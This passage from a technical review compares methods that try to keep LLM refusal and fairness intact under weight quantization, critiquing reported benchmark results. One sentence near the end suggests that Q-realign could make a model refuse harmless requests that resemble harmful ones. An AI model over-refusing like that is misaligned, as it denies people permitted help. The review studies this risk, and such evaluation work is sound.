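The most striking gains are the hardest to believe. Llama's rate of safe replies in Korean rose from 10% to 66%, although the original model's rate was only 15%, mainly because 58% of its Korean replies were invalid. A model that combines original and 4-bit weights should behave roughly like one or the other. A rate about 50 points above both suggests that something else differed between the runs, such as the prompt format or the language of the replies.

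The bias results can't show whether protection worked. On CrowS-Pairs, protection changed the AWQ scores by less than 2 points, which could easily be chance. The StereoSet scores look like random guessing. If the software picks the most likely of three continuations, two of which fit the context, random guessing would produce a fitting continuation 67% of the time and a stereotype score of 50, which means no preference for stereotypes. Every build in the full StereoSet results chose a fitting continuation 66 to 67% of the time and had a stereotype score within 2 points of 50.

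One of those builds, Gemma with SmoothQuant, was broken and gave invalid replies to nearly all the MultiJail requests. It still did well on the bias tests, scoring 65.8 overall on StereoSet, against 66.8 for the original, and moving closer to 50 on CrowS-Pairs. The classifiers for two sets of harmful requests marked all of its replies as harmful, which made it appear to have lost all refusal.

On MBBQ, a multilingual version of BBQ, the bias scores were close to zero before and after quantization. But with AWQ, Qwen's accuracy on the ambiguous English questions, where the correct answer is "unknown", fell from 84% to 80%. Al Hakim and colleagues report only bias scores for the protected builds, so we can't tell whether protection restored that accuracy.

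### Protecting safety alone

Al Hakim and colleagues came closest to protecting one behaviour alone when they tested a rival method on Llama-3.1-8B. The method used SNIP, a score designed for pruning, to choose weights by their importance for safety only. With 20% of the weights kept, the model gave harmful answers to 3.4% of the Do-Not-Answer requests, compared with 6.0% under plain AWQ and 4.8% under the combined score. But on Jigsaw, which tests whether a model labels comments about different social groups fairly, the safety-only method scored 0.730, about the same as plain AWQ (0.732), while the combined score gave 0.743.

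This is weak evidence that the two behaviours depend on separate weights. Protecting safety appeared to help one behaviour and not the other, but the safety-only build did no better than plain AWQ on HEx-PHI, and the Jigsaw differences are small. The paper also gives two quite different Jigsaw scores for the original Llama, 0.74 in the main results and 0.57 in an appendix. And the two builds differ in the scoring formula as well as in the behaviour protected.

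The reverse experiment, protecting only the fairness weights and then measuring refusal, was not done, and neither was a control that protected randomly chosen weights. The closest control protected weights that matter for ordinary text but not for fairness. Gemma's stereotype score then moved from 50.5 to 51.6. That change is small enough to be chance, and Gemma's results on this test already looked random.

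### Changing what the quantizer minimizes

Another approach keeps every weight at low precision but changes the goal of the rounding. Three newer methods aim for more than a close match to the original output, and each is designed to protect something different.

Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, calibrated on 4,212 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from StereoSet. If $X_0$ and $X_1$ are a layer's inputs for the two sentences, Fair-GPTQ looks for rounded weights $\widehat{W}$ that minimize

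$$\|WX_0 - \widehat{W}X_0\|^2 + \|WX_1 - \widehat{W}X_1\|^2 + \alpha\|\widehat{W}(X_0 - X_1)\|^2.$$

The first two terms are GPTQ's usual goal. The third is small when the layer responds similarly to both sentences, and $\alpha$ controls how much it counts (0.1 in the main tests). Before rounding the weights, the method also shifts them to make the third term smaller, so it edits the model to reduce bias.

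Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, tried to protect whatever post-training had changed. Their calibration text is 128 ordinary samples from Wikipedia articles, with no harmful requests. The loss compares the quantized model's next-token probabilities, $p_Q$, with those of the post-trained model, $p_{\text{post}}$, and the pretrained model it came from, $p_{\text{pre}}$:

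$$L = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{top}}(p_{\text{post}}\,\|\,p_Q) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{diff}}(p_{\text{pre}}\,\|\,p_Q).$$

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they match. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the post-trained model gives the highest probabilities, and it pulls the quantized model towards that model. The second term, weighted by $\alpha = 0.75$, covers the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most, and it pushes the quantized model away from the pretrained one.

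The loss can push the quantized model past the post-trained one, further from the pretrained one. Suppose the only options are "Sorry" and "Sure", and "Sorry" has a probability of 70% in the post-trained model and 65% in the pretrained one. The loss is lowest when the quantized model gives "Sorry" 85%. (An appendix to the paper states that a version with $\alpha = 1$ is lowest when the quantized and post-trained models match, but in this example that version has no minimum.) In practice the effect is limited, because the method adjusts only scalings and rotations that would cancel out without rounding. It can make the rounding error more favourable but can't otherwise change the model.

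Q-realign, from Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, is for models that have partly stopped refusing after further training. In each layer of the original, well-behaved model, they trained a linear probe to separate the activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. The quantizer then minimizes

$$(1-y)\,\|Wh - \widehat{W}\hat{h}\|^2 + y\,\lambda \log\left(1 + e^{-(w^{\top}\hat{h} + b)}\right),$$

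where $h$ and $\hat{h}$ are the activations before and after quantization, $w$ and $b$ define the probe, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. For a harmless request, $y$ is 0 and the goal is to reproduce the original output. For a harmful one, $y$ is 1 and the goal is to move the activation to the probe's "harmful" side. A probe score of −2 costs 2.13 and a score of +3 costs only 0.05. The calibration set contains 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones.

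### Whether the benefits spread

Proskurina and colleagues gave the ordinary GPTQ builds the same StereoSet sentences, so their comparison separates the effect of the new penalty from the effect of the sentences. The table shows three of their six main models. UnQover resembles the ambiguous part of BBQ, and ARC-Easy contains school science questions.

| Model | Build | BBQ | UnQover | CrowS-Pairs | ARC-Easy | Perplexity |
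|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 70.3 | 35.6 | 60.8 | 79.4 | 5.75 |
| | GPTQ | 64.6 | 33.3 | 61.7 | 78.5 | 5.88 |
| | Fair-GPTQ | 67.2 | 58.9 | 60.5 | 75.1 | 6.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 37.8 | 30.1 | 61.5 | 81.4 | 6.99 |
| | GPTQ | 48.6 | 14.0 | 60.6 | 79.5 | 7.37 |
| | Fair-GPTQ | 49.3 | 26.7 | 59.7 | 81.1 | 7.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 70.3 | 73.1 | 60.7 | 68.5 | 7.14 |
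| | GPTQ | 63.7 | 71.7 | 60.2 | 69.2 | 7.59 |
| | Fair-GPTQ | 65.5 | 73.6 | 59.3 | 69.6 | 8.26 |

Calibrating on sentences about stereotypes didn't protect bias resistance by itself. With ordinary GPTQ, BBQ accuracy fell by about 6 points in Mistral and Qwen, and Llama's UnQover accuracy halved. Ferrara's proposed cause, calibration text with no bias signal, therefore can't be the whole problem. (The original Mistral and Qwen have exactly the same BBQ score, 70.29, which may be a copying error, so one of those drops is uncertain.)

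The penalty helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. It raised Mistral's UnQover accuracy by 26 points, far above the original model's, but recovered less than half of the loss on BBQ and barely changed the CrowS-Pairs score. Over five runs with different samples of calibration sentences, UnQover accuracy averaged 49% with the penalty and 29% without it. Unrelated sentence pairs did not reduce bias, so the effect depends on the pairing. With the penalty's strength, $\alpha$, at 0.25, UnQover accuracy reached 75%, but at 0.5 it dropped to 40% and the model also got much worse at choosing sensible continuations.

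The repair for bias carries over so poorly from one bias test to another that there is little reason to expect it to carry over to other behaviours. It didn't consistently improve science knowledge. Scores on ARC-Easy fell by 3.4 points in Mistral, probably a real loss, and rose by 1.6 in Llama. Proskurina and colleagues didn't test refusal.

Wee and colleagues' results show the same kind of separation in the other direction. Their builds round both weights and activations to 4 bits. The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench and on its questions about unfairness and bias. The builds without the push use OSTQuant, the method that Wee and colleagues built on.

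| Model | Questions | Original | Without the push | With the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| | Bias | 70.9 | 68.5 | 69.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | All | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| | Bias | 55.1 | 58.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | All | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| | Bias | 66.6 | 63.2 | 64.2 |

Only Llama-3.1-8B had an overall gain clearly larger than chance, at about four standard errors. Its largest improvement was on privacy and property, from 50.0% to 58.4%. Bias scores rose in two models and fell in two, including Llama-2-13B, but chance could explain all of these changes. MMLU accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B was 62.8% without the push and 62.7% with it, so the push recovered some safety answers but none of the general knowledge lost to quantization.

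Wee and colleagues measured refusal with AdvBench, only on Qwen2-7B, and plotted the results without giving the numbers. Harmful requests succeeded least often with their method.

Tan and colleagues have the strongest refusal results, which show that refusal can change greatly with little change in knowledge. They trained Llama-2-7B further on data in which 10% of the examples were harmful, and the model then gave harmful answers to 44.2% of AdvBench requests. Q-realign cut this to 8.7% at 8 bits and 13.6% with 4-bit weights. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test was 47.8% for the 8-bit model, compared with 48.3% without Q-realign. Harmful answers fell from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, with MMLU losses of about 2 points.

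This doesn't show that ordinary rounding separates them in the same way. Eight-bit rounding errors are tiny, so most of the effect probably comes from the learned clipping of large weights, which makes Q-realign closer to a targeted edit. Tan and colleagues also didn't test over-refusal, and a method that pushes a model to refuse harmful-looking requests could easily make it refuse similar but harmless ones. When they rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, harmful answers fell to 2.9%, but only because the model could no longer write coherently.

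### Costs and missing tests

None of the four papers measures stereotypes in open-ended answers. The table lists each paper's tests of refusal and bias and the main drawback of its method.

| Source | Refusal | Bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Several sets of harmful requests | StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, Jigsaw, MBBQ | About 11 bits per weight |
| Proskurina and colleagues | None | BBQ, UnQover, CrowS-Pairs and others | Higher perplexity; same speed as GPTQ |
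| Wee and colleagues | AdvBench, one model | One SafetyBench category | 26 minutes instead of 22 for a 7B model; needs the pretrained version |
| Tan and colleagues | AdvBench | None | 1.4 GPU-hours and 7 GB of memory for a 7B model |

Nobody seems to have built a version of Fair-GPTQ for truthfulness, calibrated on pairs of true and false answers. The contrastive loss would be especially interesting to try on TruthfulQA, because models learn both facts and myths in pretraining. Pushing the quantized model away from the pretrained one could make it less likely to repeat myths without helping it recall facts, such as the year the Suez Canal opened.
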